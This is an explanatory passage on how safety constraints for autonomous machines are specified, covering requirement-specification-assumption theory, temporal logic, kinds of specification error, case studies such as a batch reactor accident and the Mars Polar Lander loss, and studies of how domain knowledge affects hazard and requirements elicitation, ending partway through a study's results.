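# Who writes the safety constraints for autonomous systems, and how expertise shapes specification errors

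## What a safety constraint is, who writes it and how it can be wrong

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a warehouse robot, a self-driving car or a computer-controlled chemical plant, that chooses its own actions for some time without a person directing each one. A safety constraint states what such a system must never or always do to avoid harm. People usually write these constraints in ordinary language first, and sometimes then in a mathematical notation that a computer can check. A specification error is a fault in the constraint itself, present even if the system follows the constraint perfectly. Replacing a worn part or fixing a programming bug will not remove it.

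A small example shows most of the difficulties. A warehouse robot arm packs boxes inside a fenced cell. People step in to clear jams and pick up fallen parcels, so somebody has written a rule: "The arm must move slowly until the person has left the cell."

### The world, the machine and the assumptions between them

The packing-cell rule concerns an arm and a person, but the control software only receives readings from a scanner and sends speed commands to a motor. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) addresses this gap by separating three kinds of statement. A requirement describes what people want to be true in the world once the machine is running. An assumption, which the paper calls an "environment property", describes what is true of the world whatever the machine does. A specification describes how the machine must behave at its boundary with the world.

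A requirement must meet three conditions to serve as a specification. It may refer only to events and states that the machine shares with its surroundings, and it may constrain only what the machine controls. The machine must also be able to determine what to do using only what has already happened.

Jackson and Zave applied their scheme to a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The zoo wants entries never to exceed payments. The turnstile's software can lock the barrier, but it cannot make anybody insert a coin, and it can detect only pushes on the barrier, not entries. Jackson and Zave connected locking to entering through two facts about the turnstile, that pushes and entries alternate and that nobody can push a locked barrier. From these they derived a rule the software can enforce, that pushes must never exceed coins. Hydraulic damping also guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a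 push and the entry that follows, then at least 10 more before the next push, so the software has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier once the credit has run out.

Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, wrote the general relation as E, S ⊢ R. Given the assumptions E and the specification S, a reader must be able to deduce the requirement R, and must be able to do so with no further knowledge of the environment. For the packing cell, the pieces might look like this:

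- Requirement: whenever a person is in the cell, the arm moves slowly.
- Specification: whenever the scanner reads "occupied", the software sends the low-speed command.
- First assumption: whenever a person is in the cell, the scanner reads "occupied".
- Second assumption: whenever the software sends the low-speed command, the arm moves slowly.

The deduction runs from the person to the scanner, from the scanner to the command and from the command to the arm. If either assumption is false, the deduction fails, however good the code is. The second assumption is false as stated, because a fast arm needs time to brake. An engineer could repair the deduction, much as Jackson and Zave did with the damping, by extending the scanner's field beyond the edge of the cell so that the arm has slowed by the time anyone arrives, but this requires a new assumption about how fast people walk.

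Some assumptions are more reliable than others. Van Lamsweerde, in *From Worlds to Machines*, separates properties that hold by natural law from hypotheses that usually hold and from expectations about what people will do. "People walk into the cell and do not run" is an expectation. The machine cannot enforce it, so somebody has to write a procedure and train the staff. His own example is a controller that releases a car's handbrake when the engine speed rises. The designers assume that a rising engine speed means the driver is pressing the accelerator and therefore wants to set off. On a hot day the air conditioner also raises the engine speed, so the brake releases when the driver does not want to move, even though the software has met its specification. Van Lamsweerde suspects a similar false assumption behind a serious landing incident at Warsaw airport.

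Sometimes no specification can satisfy a requirement. Jackson imagines a customer who wants a lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. An engineer can state this requirement exactly, but no software can meet it with ordinary lift equipment, because the buttons and sensors do not identify individuals. The packing-cell rule has the same problem because it refers to "the person". If two people enter and one leaves, a scanner that only detects presence can show that somebody is still there, but not who.

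### Verification and validation

Verification is checking that a system meets its specification. Validation is checking that the specification states what people need. NASA's handbook chapter *Product Validation* contrasts proving that "the product was done right" with proving that "the right product was done". NASA applies validation mainly to the finished product, in its intended surroundings and with its expected operators where possible. Scukanec and van Gaasbeek (2011) also apply it to the requirements, asking whether they properly represent the customer's need. Validating the requirements matters more for safety constraints because it can catch an error before anyone builds the machine.

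An engineer could verify the packing-cell software by simulating a million scanner readings and checking that the low-speed command follows every "occupied". The software could pass every test and still be dangerous if people lean over the fence to grab parcels without stepping inside. A packer might mention this if anyone asked. NASA's handbook discusses systems that pass verification and then fail validation. Its main advice is to work out early how people will use the system and to keep talking to them as the design changes.

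Better verification tools do not close this gap. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects mathematical proofs about software to become routine because of AI, and concludes that the challenge will then move to defining the specification correctly.

### Properties of sequences, and a notation for them

"Slowly until the person has left" describes behavior over time, so checking it requires a sequence of states, recorded or imagined, called a trace. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalized an older distinction between two classes of property. Informally, a safety property is a requirement that some bad thing never happens. If a trace violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable moment, and nothing that happens later can undo it. A liveness property is a requirement that some good thing eventually happens. No finite part of a trace can violate a liveness property,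 because the good thing might still happen later.

The technical meaning of "safety" does not fully match the everyday one. "The arm never moves fast while someone is in the cell" is a safety property. "After an emergency stop, the arm eventually releases whatever it is gripping" is a liveness property, although a person with a trapped hand would consider it a matter of safety. If the arm must let go within two seconds, the requirement becomes a safety property, because an observer can identify the moment at which the arm broke the rule.

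Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a notation for statements of both kinds. It adds a few operators to ordinary logic, and four are enough for most constraints: G for always, F for eventually, X for next and U for until. In the traces below, s means "the arm is slow" and c means "the cell is clear of people". Each pair of braces lists what is true at one moment, and the last moment repeats forever.

| Formula | Reading | Trace that satisfies it | Trace that violates it |
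|---|---|---|---|
| G s | s holds at every moment | {s} {s, c} {s} | {s} {s} {c} |
| F c | c holds at some moment, now or later | {s} {s} {c} | {s} {s} {s} |
| X s | s holds at the next moment | { } {s} {c} | {s} {c} {c} |
| s U c | c holds at some moment, and s holds at every moment before it | {s} {s} {c} | {s} { } {c} |

A formula with no operator at all, such as a bare s, speaks only about the first moment.

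The until operator, U, needs the most care. The trace {s} {s} {s} also violates s U c, because the arm stays slow forever but the cell never clears, and U requires that it clear. Alpern and Schneider use until as their example of a property that belongs to neither class and combines one of each. Here, the safety property is that the arm does not speed up before the cell is clear, and the liveness property is that the cell eventually clears. No controller can bring about the liveness property, since the person decides when to leave, so a specification that includes it fails Jackson and Zave's test about control. A variant, weak until, omits the liveness requirement. The English word "until" can mean either operator, and a writer who uses it may never have thought about which one they meant.

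Signal temporal logic (STL) extends the same ideas to measured quantities and time limits, so an author can require that speed stay below a given bound for ten seconds.

### Six kinds of specification error

Jackson traced such failures to requirements that developers had not identified correctly, had expressed obscurely or imprecisely, or had based on faulty reasoning about the environment. A finer division into six kinds is more useful for comparing constraint authors, because different knowledge helps protect against each kind. The packing-cell rule can go wrong in all six ways.

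- *Omission*: the constraint leaves out a case that matters. "The arm must move slowly until the operator has left the cell" gives no protection to a cleaner or a repair technician.
- *False assumption*: the constraint depends on something untrue about the world. "The arm must move slowly until the floor scanner reads empty" is sound only if everyone in the cell is standing on the floor. A technician who has climbed onto the conveyor is not.
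- *Ambiguity*: competent readers can take the words in more than one way. The original sentence already qualifies. "Slowly" has no number attached, "the person" could mean the last one in or everybody, and somebody with one foot across the line has left the cell according to one reader and not according to another. Jackson's remedy is to build descriptions only from terms whose instances people can reliably recognise, and to write down how to recognise them.
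- *Wrong formalization*: the author's meaning is clear, but the formula says something else. Suppose the author means that the arm is slow whenever a person is present, and writes "if a person is present, the arm is slow" in LTL without the operator "always". The formula then constrains only the first moment. If the cell is empty when the system starts, the arm may do anything it likes from then on.
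- *Conflict between rules*: each constraint is reasonable alone, and in some situation the system cannot satisfy both. Put the packing-cell rule beside "The arm must clear a jammed conveyor at full speed". A jam is exactly what brings people into the cell.
- *Over-restriction*: the constraint forbids more than preventing harm requires. "The arm must not move at all until the person has left the cell" sounds like the cautious choice. But an arm that has pinned somebody against the fence may not back away under this rule, and on an ordinary day it stops the line every time someone picks up a parcel.

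The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. Failing to account for a technician on the conveyor is an omission if the author never considered that someone might climb onto it, and a false assumption if the author considered it and decided that nobody would. A strict rule is an over-restriction only when the author could have protected people equally well with a less strict one. Jackson and Zave's turnstile software limits pushes even though the zoo cares only about entries, and they call this strengthening inevitable because nothing can stop an entry after a push.

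### Four groups of authors

Jackson saw a specification as a bridge between expertise in the environment and expertise in designing and building software. A comparison of the people who write safety constraints also has to include experts in formal logic, because some constraints are written in it, and ordinary users, because they now set some of the rules for the robots around them.

A domain expert knows the process or setting the system works in. In the warehouse, this might be a shift supervisor who has watched people lean over the fence for years. Domain experts are well placed to state requirements and challenge assumptions, and Jackson recommends checking descriptions of the environment with them. But they may not know what the scanner can detect or how the software will interpret a word like "until".

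An engineer designs or programs the system, with or without training in formal logic, and knows its sensors, delays and braking distance. The engineer may write the constraint in terms of what the machine can measure, treating "scanner reads empty" as if it meant "cell is empty". A reviewer with the same background could miss the substitution because the two phrases are so similar.

Formal-methods specialists are trained to write and analyse specifications in mathematical logic. They can distinguish the "strong until" operator from "weak until" and check whether a requirement follows from a specification and its assumptions, but they can't use logic alone to establish whether those assumptions are true. A specialist who has never seen the packing cell can reason correctly from a false assumption about where people stand.

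A lay user uses the system without professional training in its domain or its engineering. Someone with a robot in the kitchen knows better than anyone else which shelf the child can reach and what would count as a nuisance. But they have little reason to know which hazards have hurt people elsewhere, or how literally a machine will apply a rule.

These profiles suggest where each group might be expected to go wrong, but they need to be tested against evidence. They describe roles, and one person can hold several. For example, a nurse is a domain expert on the ward and a lay user of the vacuum cleaner at home. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed 29 researchers alongside their students to study how people understand LTL. Of the researchers, 22 worked at least partly in formal methods, 14 in AI or machine learning and three in robotics, so some worked in more than one field.

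The meaning of "expert" also varies between studies. All 29 of those researchers had met LTL before, but they were deliberately not asked to rate their expertise, partly because they might have judged it by different standards. *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, a later survey by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, collected 24 responses from a symposium on temporal logic for AI and describes the attendees as world-class researchers. Eleven respondents said they knew the particular logic being tested, and six of the responses arrived later, possibly from attendees' colleagues. An "expert" error rate from either survey therefore describes people whose work is related to temporal logic. It may not apply to specialists who write specifications for a living, and it is very weak evidence about experts in packing, nursing or driving.

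## Specification errors behind industrial and vehicle incidents

Accident investigations show which specification errors reach working machines, because investigators usually reconstruct both what a control system did and what its designers had specified. But investigators often name the project stage where things went wrong, such as specification or maintenance, without recording the training of whoever wrote the faulty rule.

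### How often the specification is to blame

*Out of control* (2003), a booklet from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), gives figures for those stages. It analyses accidents involving control systems, the equipment that runs machinery and keeps it within safe limits. The booklet describes 12 incidents in detail and summarises 22 more, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* (2004). The 12 include fatal crushing, amputation, gas releases, an acid spill, a drilling rig that began to list and a radiation shield that malfunctioned. HSE assigned each of the 34 incidents one primary cause.

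| Stage at which the primary cause arose | Share | Approximate count |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

The last column gives the whole numbers that best fit the percentages. Commissioning is the testing and handover before a plant enters service, so about two-thirds of the causes (22 of 34) were in place before normal operation began.

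"Specification" probably covers two different failures here. Jones, in *Computers in Chemical Plant*, gave an early version of the same HSE analysis around the end of 1990, with eight causes instead of five. Jones attributed just over 10% of incidents to poor specification of functions (what the control system must do) and just over 30% to poor safety integrity (how dependably the system protects people). Together these come close to the booklet's 44% for specification. The two versions differ more on operation and maintenance, to which Jones attributed more than 20% of incidents and the booklet attributes 15%.

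If the booklet did merge the two, then in roughly three in four of its "specification" failures, nobody had asked for enough protection. Jones cited a lack of back-up and safety devices as evidence of poor safety integrity, and unrecognised hazards as evidence of poor functional specification. Different people are likely to notice these two kinds of omission, because recognising a hazard takes knowledge of the process, while deciding whether one sensor is enough takes knowledge of how control equipment fails.

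The 44% comes from 15 of 34 incidents, which were not a random sample. Even if they had been, a standard 95% confidence interval would run from about 29% to 61%. Jones says that HSE inspectors collected reports of accidents and incidents that came to their attention, which probably left out many faults that hurt nobody. HSE also wrote the booklet to raise awareness, using cases in which somebody could have prevented an obvious defect. HSE maintains that the lessons still apply, but it has not changed the incident analysis since the first edition in 1995, so all the incidents are more than thirty years old.

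Assigning one primary cause to each incident also makes the figures harder to interpret. After almost any accident, someone can write a rule that would have prevented it, so an investigator could blame nearly everything on the specification. HSE's analysts put more than half of the incidents under other headings, but some of those could also have been classed as specification errors. For example, when a company modifies a plant and nobody rechecks the old safety rules against the new layout, the cause is both a change after commissioning and a specification that no longer fits. The figures support little more than the claim that specification errors accounted for a large share of the accidents HSE looked at.

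### A water alarm and a chemical reactor

Individual cases show more about how the errors arise. The chemical engineer Trevor Kletz describes one in O'Reilly's *Control*, a chapter of his book *What Went Wrong?*. The water supply at one site normally had enough pressure for firefighting. If the pressure fell, an alarm sounded and staff made an alternative supply available. One day somebody shut off the water by mistake, but the alarm stayed silent because the water in the pipe was still under pressure.

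According to Kletz, the designers wanted an instrument that detected when water was unavailable, but they asked for, and got, one that detected low pressure. In Jackson's terms, they had a sound requirement and a working specification, but connected them with the false assumption that a lost supply always shows up as low pressure. A failed pump or a burst main does lower the pressure, but a closed valve does not, at least while nobody is drawing water. The pressure would presumably have dropped, and the alarm sounded, when somebody opened the first fire hose.

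A flow meter might have been no better, since zero flow can mean either that the supply is gone or that nobody is using it. A position switch on the valve would have detected this particular mistake. Seeing this doesn't require an understanding of electronics. A fitter who isolates pipes for repair learns early that a closed-off line can stay under pressure, and might have spotted the problem if asked, "When would this alarm not go off?"

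Kletz also investigated an accident in which the fault lay in the wording of an instruction. Brazendale and Lloyd retell it from his 1983 account in *The Design and Validation of Software Used in Control Systems*. The plant was a computer-controlled batch reactor, which makes a chemical one load at a time. The programmers were told that if any alarm occurred on the plant, the program should leave all the control variables as they were and sound an alarm.

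On one occasion the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil, just after reactant had gone into the batch. The program sounded the alarm and left the controls as they were, including the cooling water, which was flowing at a low rate. The operators were busy investigating the oil and did not notice the reactor overheating. The reaction ran out of control and the reactor discharged its contents into the atmosphere.

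The instruction was not a stupid one. If something is wrong on a plant and nobody yet knows what, there is a good case for stopping the computer from making adjustments until a person has had a look, particularly if the alarm might mean that a sensor is faulty. The trouble is that "leave the control variables as they were" has at least two meanings:

- *Hold the process steady.* The temperature stays where it is, so the program must open the cooling valve further as the reaction gives off more heat.
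- *Hold the controls steady.* The cooling valve stays where it is, so the temperature goes wherever the reaction takes it.

The program held the controls steady. Brazendale and Lloyd do not report what whoever wrote the instruction intended, but a process engineer would most likely have wanted the process held steady. Or the writer may have been picturing a plant that had already settled down, where a fixed valve gives a fixed temperature. The two meanings then lead to the same behavior, and nobody has a reason to notice the ambiguity. The gearbox alarm came just after somebody had charged the reactor, when the two meanings differed most. An HSE checklist that Brazendale and Lloyd reprint includes a question about whether a specification states the different requirements for start-up, normal operation and shutdown. Answering it for the reactor might have exposed the problem.

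Kletz found that a team had carried out a hazard and operability study, in which a group works through a plant design asking what could deviate from the intended operation and with what result. But the people concerned did not understand what went on inside the computer, and the programmers were unsure what it meant to keep the control variables as they were.

Brazendale and Lloyd argue that engineers have a vital role in specifying requirements because "it is they who know the plant best". The reactor accident only partly supports this. People who knew the plant had examined it for hazards, but the accident still happened because they could not tell how a program would apply their instruction. A programmer could probably have prevented it by asking, "Do you mean the valve or the temperature?" The programmers had enough doubt to ask, but their doubt did not lead to a clear answer. Rank, deadlines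 or habit could explain this as much as expertise.

Brazendale and Lloyd expected analysing requirements mathematically to help, but they pointed out that it would not reveal what nobody had foreseen. A formal specification for the reactor would have required somebody to write either "temperature constant" or "valve position constant". Having to choose might have prompted a conversation with a process engineer. It might also have led a programmer to pick the valve, and a verification tool could then have proved that the program always held the cooling-water valve in position, as specified.

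HSE inspectors found similar confusion across a range of companies and processes. Jones lists "mismatch of understanding" and vague specifications among the problems, and complains that the same concerns had persisted since an earlier review. Brazendale and Lloyd also cite divided responsibility as a cause, because the electrical, chemical and computer engineers on a project might each assume that one of the others was responsible for a requirement.

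### Spacecraft and the gaps between specialist teams

The reactor involved process staff and programmers, who might be expected to misunderstand each other. Similar errors still occur in spacecraft projects, which employ engineers on all sides and do far more testing. *Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) discusses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which had to control its own descent. When the lander deployed its legs on the way down, the movement generated spurious signals. The onboard software interpreted these as a landing and shut down the descent engines while the craft was still in the air, causing it to crash.

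According to Leveson, this noise was normal and expected, and the legs had not malfunctioned. The software had not malfunctioned either. Its engineers had been told that such signals would indicate a landing, and they had programmed it accordingly.

Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, in which every part meets its own requirements and the harm comes from how the parts affect one another. She puts the British batch reactor in the same class and contrasts both with component failure accidents, in which something breaks. Engineers define a failure as not performing an intended function, so neither accident involved a failure by that definition. Methods designed to find failures are therefore likely to miss this kind of error. Leveson says that duplicating components, a standard protection for electromechanical equipment, is ineffective against accidents that arise from software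 and digital systems. For example, a second leg sensor of the same type would probably have registered the same jolt.

She locates the fault in the overall system design, because the designers had not accounted for every interaction between the legs and the engine software. It can also be called a specification error, because the rule "when the leg sensors signal contact, cut the engines" relied on the false assumption that only the ground could produce the signal. The two descriptions are compatible, but they assign responsibility differently. A specification has an author who might have checked its assumptions, whereas checking how two subsystems interact may be nobody's job, even when each team knows its own subsystem well. If the sensor noise was expected, somebody working on the legs presumably knew about it, so the project already had the information that would have saved the lander.

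In van Lamsweerde's handbrake example, too, an engineer used a measurable signal to stand for an event without considering that the signal had a second cause.

Robyn Lutz, a software engineering researcher at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, had found this kind of problem in older spacecraft. Her 1993 study covers errors that testers found in the software of the Voyager and Galileo probes. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017) summarizes the study under its original title. Lutz classed errors as safety-related if their effects were potentially significant or catastrophic, and she counted 87 for Voyager and 122 for Galileo. She traced each one from the fault in the program to the human error that produced it, and then to the weakness in the project that had made the human error likely.

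She sorted the program faults into four types. In a behavioral fault, the software performs a required function incorrectly. Behavioral faults made up 52% of the Voyager errors (about 45) and 47% of the Galileo errors (about 57). In an operating fault, the software lacks a required operation, often a check that incoming data is reasonable. A conditional fault is nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit, such as a threshold set too high. An interface fault is an incorrect interaction with another component. Conditional faults stand out because 73% of them were safety-related. A wrong number is a small mistake, but in control software that number often determines when a protective action begins.

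These percentages do not measure specification errors directly. A behavioral fault is a departure from the functional requirements, so the requirement may have been sound. Lutz's second and third steps are more informative. The main human error behind the behavioral, operating and conditional faults was failing to recognise or understand the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved a missing requirement. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams rather than within them, often between software developers and systems engineers. The underlying causes were undocumented hardware behavior and interface specifications that were never written down or passed on. The software developers were working from incomplete information and false assumptions about the environment their program would run in.

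Lutz also compared safety-related errors with other errors, a comparison that HSE's accident figures don't allow. The safety-related errors tended to come from inadequate requirements, while the others more often came from design. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to accompany safety-related functional faults as other functional faults. Because both groups of errors came from the same projects and were examined by the same analyst, this comparison is better evidence than the 44% from *Out of control* that safety depends especially on the specification.

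Lutz's data also avoid one of HSE's selection problems, because testers caught the errors before they could cause an accident. But her study is limited to two projects at one space agency, and all the people involved were professionals. HSE counted incidents by primary cause, while Lutz counted program faults and then their origins, so the two sets of figures should not be averaged or used to rank chemical plants against spacecraft.

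She recommends that developers "modularize responsibility in a development project without modularizing communication". Each team should be responsible for its part of the system, but its members should still talk informally with other teams about the whole system. She also recommends formal specification alongside ordinary language, and requirements for "defensive design", such as checking that inputs are valid and deciding in advance how the software should behave under unexpected conditions. A defensive requirement can sometimes protect against a hazard that its author has not identified. For example, an author doesn't need to know about noise from the legs to require that the software ignore any landing signal while the craft is still high above the ground.

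Lutz and Mikulski, in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, argue that engineers on complicated or embedded systems, including spacecraft, keep discovering requirements into deployment and beyond. Some omissions therefore involve facts that nobody could have known until the machine was operating. Better communication could not have prevented these omissions, and they are not failures by an individual author or profession.

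### Conflicting rules and people who break them

Leveson uses an automated train to show how safety rules can conflict. One constraint is that the doors must not open unless the train has stopped and lined up with a platform. Another is that the doors must open anywhere in an emergency evacuation. A train that stops in a smoke-filled tunnel cannot satisfy both. An engineer working only on the door mechanism could easily write the first constraint without learning of the second, which is more likely to come from the train crew or the fire service.

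A human driver in the tunnel would open the doors. Leveson says many operators have prevented accidents by ignoring a prescribed procedure that was unsafe in the circumstances. She also says accidents have happened because operators followed the instructions from their training, and gives the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island as an example. Departing from procedure can also cause accidents, and she observes that organisations tend to praise operators for it when the result is good and punish them when it is bad.

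This matters for autonomous systems because a person who follows a rule can also notice that it does not fit. If the reactor's owners had given their alarm instruction to an experienced operator instead of a programmer, the operator would probably have watched the temperature after charging the reactor and turned up the cooling water, whatever the instruction said. Once the rule was in the program, its wording had to be right for every moment when an alarm could occur. The operators were still there, but the alarm had drawn their attention to the gearbox.

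### Whose knowledge was missing

The table below separates what the sources report about each case from what one can reasonably infer. The error kinds are the six from the previous section, which no investigator used.

| Case | Reported | Inferred error kind | Who could probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water alarm | Designers asked for low-pressure detection and wanted detection of a lost supply | False assumption | Maintenance staff or a process engineer |
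| Batch reactor | Programmers were unsure of the instruction, and the people concerned with the hazard study did not understand the computer | Ambiguity, and omission of the period just after charging | A process engineer and a programmer working together |
| Mars Polar Lander | The noise was expected, and the software engineers understood the signals to mean landing | False assumption | Engineers who worked on the legs |
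| Voyager and Galileo | Missing requirements, undocumented hardware behavior and poor communication between teams | Omission and false assumption | Hardware and systems engineers |
| Train doors (an illustration, not an accident) | Two safety constraints conflict | Conflict between rules | Train crew or emergency planners |

Some of these labels are debatable. The lander's designers may never have considered whether anything besides the ground could trigger the leg sensors, in which case "omission" fits as well as "false assumption". The last column is an educated guess for every case except the reactor, where there is direct testimony about what the people involved understood.

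Two of the six kinds of error, wrong formalization and over-restriction, do not appear. There is no sign that anybody wrote the water, reactor or lander rules in a formal logic, so wrong formalization was probably not possible. Over-restriction may be missing because a rule that is too strict usually stops production without hurting anyone. Its harm may also be indirect. If workers bypass an overcautious guard to get a job done and somebody is injured, an investigator could well record the bypass under operation and maintenance.

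None of the rules here came from a lay user, so the cases cannot show which of the four groups writes the safest constraints. They do show that professional skill in one area gave little protection against errors that depended on knowledge of another. The lander's software engineers seem to have programmed their rule correctly, and the reactor's programmers wrote a program that reliably froze its controls.

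The experts in the last column might still have missed the errors. Somebody on the lander project probably knew about the noise but did not connect it with the engines. An engineer can know a fact for years without seeing it as a hazard, especially if the rule that makes it dangerous belongs to another team and nobody has asked about it.

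## Deciding who identifies the hazards

If no one identifies a hazard, no one will write a constraint for it, and verification will not reveal the omission. Work on safety constraints therefore starts with a plain list of what must not happen, before any work on wording. The people who run the process and the people who design the machine usually draw up this list, and the two groups tend to leave out different things.

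### What domain experts leave out

Some of what an experienced worker knows is tacit, meaning that she uses it without putting it into words. A packer may step wide around one corner of the conveyor because parcels fall there, and have no memory of learning to do so. If an engineer asks her for hazards, she will probably list accidents and near misses, and the corner won't come up. Reichental, in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of interview techniques*, describes it as widely acknowledged that experts have difficulty articulating tacit knowledge in interviews. *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of 75 articles, lists the transfer of knowledge from domain experts among the field's key challenges. (Requirements engineering is the work of finding out and writing down what a system must do.)

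The expert blind spot is a different problem from tacit knowledge. Education researchers use the term for teachers who know a subject so well that they misjudge what beginners find difficult. An expert with a blind spot could easily state the missing fact, but assumes everybody knows it. The packer might never mention that the belt jerks forward when a jam clears, because she thinks it's obvious that belts do that. A naive question can bring out such a fact. Tacit knowledge may take more effort to uncover, such as watching her work or asking her to talk through her last shift.

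Experts may not be able to correct for this by trying harder, so telling them to keep an open mind is a weak safeguard. *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews* (Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi, 2012) reviews psychological experiments by Jennifer Wiley in which people with a lot of relevant knowledge fixated on a narrow range of solutions to creative problems. Warning them not to rely on that knowledge did not help when the problem contained misleading items. Other work covered in the review found that experts overestimate how well they have understood a text in their own field.

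In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) tested the work of two multidisciplinary teams at British hospitals. Each team had analysed how its hospital used two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin, by listing what could go wrong at each step and scoring how serious it would be. The teams described the steps in much the same way but listed different failures. They also disagreed about severity, according to the summary by AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety site run by a US government agency. Both teams missed failures that other health professionals identified, including the category that staff reported most often. Two teams are too few to show how typical this is, but in these cases a mix of clinical professions did not guarantee a complete list.

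### What engineers leave out

Engineers often begin with a description of the design, which two of their most common methods require. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the method the hospital teams used, an engineer takes each component in turn and asks how it could fail and what would follow. Fault tree analysis (FTA) can explain a hazard thoroughly by working backwards from it to the combinations of events that could cause it, but somebody has to identify the hazard first.

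Engineers using either method can consider how people behave around a machine, but little in a design description prompts them to. A drawing of the packing cell shows the fence, the gate and the scanner, but not that the night shift props the gate open when jams come every few minutes.

In Leveson's method, systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst first names the losses to avoid and draws a diagram of who or what controls what. The analyst then asks which control actions could be unsafe and how each could happen, even when no component has failed. The diagram can include operators as controllers alongside the software, so the analyst examines their actions in the same way.

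In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) compared the three methods using 21 engineering and computing students at the University of Stuttgart, split into three groups of seven. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system (train doors, anti-lock brakes or an aircraft collision-warning system). The students had two hours of training in each method and two hours to apply it.

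| Method | Average share of all safety requirements listed | Average share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTA | 23% | 40% | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 63% | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 44% | 70% | 116 minutes |

The differences in the number of requirements were statistically significant. The groups took about a third longer with STPA than with FTA but produced nearly twice as many requirements, so the extra time seems to have been worthwhile.

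However, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had no independent list of the hazards in each system, so they calculated "recall" (the first column) by dividing each group's count by the total that all the groups found. This is why the three averages add up to 100%. A hazard that every group missed does not affect the score, and a long list of unnecessary requirements would raise it. The whole comparison also rests on nine group reports.

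The experiment also doesn't show how the methods perform for experienced analysts, since only five of the students had any background in safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe an earlier experiment by Jung and colleagues that came closer to this question. It compared ordinary fault trees with a version organised around components, first with seven academic staff and then with eleven domain experts from industry. The component version seemed potentially useful for people with little or no experience of fault trees. That fits the idea that a structured method partly makes up for missing experience, but neither experiment compared engineers with the people who operate the system.

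### Does it help to know the domain?

If experts leave things out, a skilled interviewer might uncover them, and the interviewer's own knowledge of the domain could help or get in the way. Hadar and colleagues studied this with two successive classes of final-year information systems students, 31 in one year and 38 in the next. The students interviewed each other in classroom simulations and real customers for their graduation projects.

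Students who knew the domain asked more specific questions. With real customers, the nine teams with domain knowledge averaged 4.7 specific questions, compared with 1.0 for the 12 teams without it. The gap was smaller in the classroom, at 2.6 compared with 1.7. A general question, such as how many people will use the system, suits almost any project. A specific question about the packing cell might be "What do you do when a parcel is stuck halfway into the gripper?", and an interviewer has to know something about packing to ask it.

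The same knowledge led some students to skip questions. One left out those that seemed trivial and later realised that this had, in effect, meant answering for the customer. Students made only 17 negative comments about domain knowledge against 222 positive ones, and 15 of the 17 came from students who had it, since those without it could hardly notice a problem they had never experienced. Five practising analysts, with eight to 16 years' experience, took the drawbacks more seriously, and all five raised the danger of a fixed point of view. One admitted, "Sometimes I don't even let the customer complete the sentence", and added that the guess at what the customer meant was sometimes wrong.

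More specific questions do not necessarily produce a more complete list. Aranda, Dieste and Juristo measured completeness directly in *Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*. Fourteen master's students in Madrid held 30-minute interviews with one of two people playing the customer, then wrote down what they had learned. The researchers had listed every element of each problem beforehand, so they could calculate the percentage each student captured. Every student tackled one familiar and one unfamiliar domain, and 13 of them repeated the exercise with two new domains after a course in requirements engineering.

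| Factor | Difference in elements captured | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the domain | 7.3 percentage points | 2.6 to 12.0 |
| Before or after the course | 20.9 points | 14.3 to 27.5 |
| Which of the two customers the student interviewed | 26.7 points | 15.3 to 38.2 |

Domain knowledge helped, but much less than the other two factors. The effect was statistically significant only when Aranda and colleagues combined both rounds. They may have underestimated it, because ten students said they were familiar with stock trading, one of the domains meant to be unfamiliar. Some of the gain after the course may have come from ordinary practice. The difference between the two customers is the most striking result, since both were researchers who had prepared the same material. It suggests that interviewing a second operator could help identify hazards more than finding an interviewer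 who knows about packing.

Interviews by students who knew the domain were also shorter, at roughly 24 minutes compared with 30 for the other students. Aranda and colleagues suggest that students who know the domain may infer what the customer needs instead of asking, which would match the skipped questions in Hadar and colleagues' Haifa study.

None of these interviews was about hazards. Aranda and colleagues counted what the system had to do and left out "non-functional" requirements, where engineers often place safety. The results are useful evidence about how people get knowledge from experts, but people may miss hazards for different reasons than they miss features.

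### Adding somebody who does not know the domain

At a NATO conference in 1969, Burkinshaw advised software developers to "get some intelligent ignoramus to read through your documentation". The computer scientist Daniel Berry later came to a similar view after doing better than he expected on specifications in fields he knew nothing about. He argued that a person with no assumptions about a domain asks questions that expose everyone else's assumptions.

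In *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, Niknafs and Berry tested the idea using a subject that participants either knew well or did not know at all. They chose word processing in right-to-left languages, such as Persian and Hebrew, which few North American programmers have used. Forty teams of three students each had a half-hour introduction and then half an hour to list ideas for features. Each possible mix of newcomers and people who knew the domain was represented by ten teams. Expert judges decided whether each idea was relevant without knowing which team had produced it.

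| Newcomers in the team | Average ideas | Average relevant ideas | Relevant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 10.3 | 44% |
| 1 | 16.5 | 8.4 | 51% |
| 2 | 18.3 | 8.6 | 47% |
| 3 | 31.9 | 8.2 | 26% |

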